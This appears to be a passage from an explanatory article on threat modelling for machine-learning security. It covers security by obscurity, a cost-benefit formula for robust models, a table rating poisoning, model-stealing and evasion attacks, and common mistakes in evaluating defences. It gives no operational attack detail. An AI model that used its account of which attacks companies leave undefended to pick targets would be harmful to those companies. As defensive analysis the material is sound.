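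These failures mostly favour the attacker. Anderson gives an extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one, but a defender who works for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that same bug. An image classifier with a huge number of adversarial inputs may be in a similar position.

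A closed system has an advantage when its testers know more than its attackers, provided that the owner can fix what the testers find. In Anderson's ideal case, λ cancels because testers without access to the design do most of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave government testers more information than attackers have, so secrecy slowed the attackers more than the testers.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, questions how inventive the attacker should be assumed to be. Modern cryptographers limit the attacker's computing power but assume that he will find any practical attack that exists, which makes him an "omnipotent programmer". Because an attack can be easy to run but very hard to invent, Pavlovic proposes also measuring its logical complexity, roughly the number of steps needed to work it out from a description of the system.

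Pavlovic imagines a system that nobody can break without producing a proof that P ≠ NP, an unsolved problem in computer science with a $1 million prize. Most computer scientists think it is true, so an attack may well exist. The system could still protect a million dollars, because the thief would leave behind a proof worth at least as much. He leaves the full mathematical theory to future work and doesn't show how to build a practical system that is this hard to attack.

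His attacker of limited ability realistically describes many spammers, but most defences for learned systems don't make attacks hard to invent. The attacks that beat thirteen image defences in 2020 needed no new techniques. Also, once one capable person has invented an attack, others can use it. Fred B. Schneider (not Bruce Schneier) notes in *Schneider on Security* (2007) that designing an attack and launching it may take very different amounts of resources. AI assistants may reduce both amounts, so a company that relies on its attackers' lack of skill should review that assumption often.

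### Does the company need a robust model at all?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily mislead. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. Suppose a share p of all inputs are attacks, every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

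z = A · p.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 points of accuracy. This leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. (Two of their printed equations contain slips, but this break-even result is correct.)

The result changes dramatically if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs c times as much, the same assumptions give

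z = A · p · c / (1 − p + p · c).

With c = 100, the company in Raff and colleagues' example could give up almost 48 points of accuracy before the robust model stopped being worthwhile. They accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. A bank should therefore not rely on the equal-cost version.

Another of their assumptions overstates how accurate robust models are under attack. The robust image classifier that Eykholt's group tested was right on only about half of the images under the strongest attack. Under the simple formula, this classifier becomes worthwhile when attacks make up about 11% of inputs, but its measured accuracy raises the threshold to 17.5%.

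Raff and colleagues next judge which attacks an average company should worry about.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means the company can reduce the risk in other ways, such as differential privacy. "Impractical" means the attack would work, but getting the necessary information would cost the attacker too much. The ratings are Raff and colleagues' own judgement, informed by published cases.

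They recommend trying cheaper measures first. A company can digitally sign each training example together with its label, so that later tampering is obvious. It can require a credit card for access. It can also check a random sample of predictions by hand to estimate p. If 3,000 random checks find no attacks, p is probably below 0.1%, although this counts only attacks that the checkers can recognise.

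Some organisations do need more. Raff and colleagues name governments and their suppliers, banks and other valuable targets, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They advise these organisations to assess which attacks each model faces, make the models at highest risk more robust, and change the surrounding processes to make attacks harder or less harmful. The payment company with the fraud detector would belong in this group.

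The weakest part of their argument is the white-box column, where they put the probability of an attack at about zero. They acknowledge that a data breach can make such attacks possible, and call a robust model "a secondary line of defense" if that happens. But the company has to make the model robust before the breach. A tiny probability can also matter when the harm is large. For example, a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $100 million costs $100,000 a year on average.

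Evidence also counts against two of their other claims. They doubt that anyone who could build a model would bother to steal one, but Anthropic's 2026 reports describe millions of exchanges that it believes competitors used to copy Claude. They also cite the Barrage of Random Transforms, which Raff helped to design, as a defence that stayed effective for several years, but Sitawarin's group had already shown in 2022 that it was much weaker than its designers' tests suggested. Their advice to try cheap measures first doesn't depend on either claim.

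### Common mistakes

Schneider warns against designing a defence before describing the threats, because the defence may then protect against the wrong adversary. A reader can suspect this mistake when a threat model includes only attacks that the defence stops.

| Mistake | What a reader will see |
|---|---|
| Testing only with attacks older than the defence | No account of how the testers adapted an attack to this defence |
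| Using "black-box" as a complete threat model | No list of what the attacker knows, and no query budget |
| Ignoring the chance of a leak | A low success rate for uninformed attackers, with no result for full knowledge |
| Treating the worst case as a forecast | Predicted losses based on full knowledge, with no estimate of how many attackers will have it |
| Trusting a weak test | Better-informed attackers do worse |
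| Judging a key by its length | The number of possible keys, but no serious attempt to find the right one |
| Adding a secret after a defence fails | An attacker who knows less in the designers' reply than in their original paper |
| Comparing defences unfairly | An attacker who knows everything about one defence but has to guess the other's key |
| Confusing knowledge with power | A "fully informed" attacker who also controls a quarter of the clients |
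| Taking silence as safety | A statement that nobody has reported an attack, without evidence that anyone would have noticed one |
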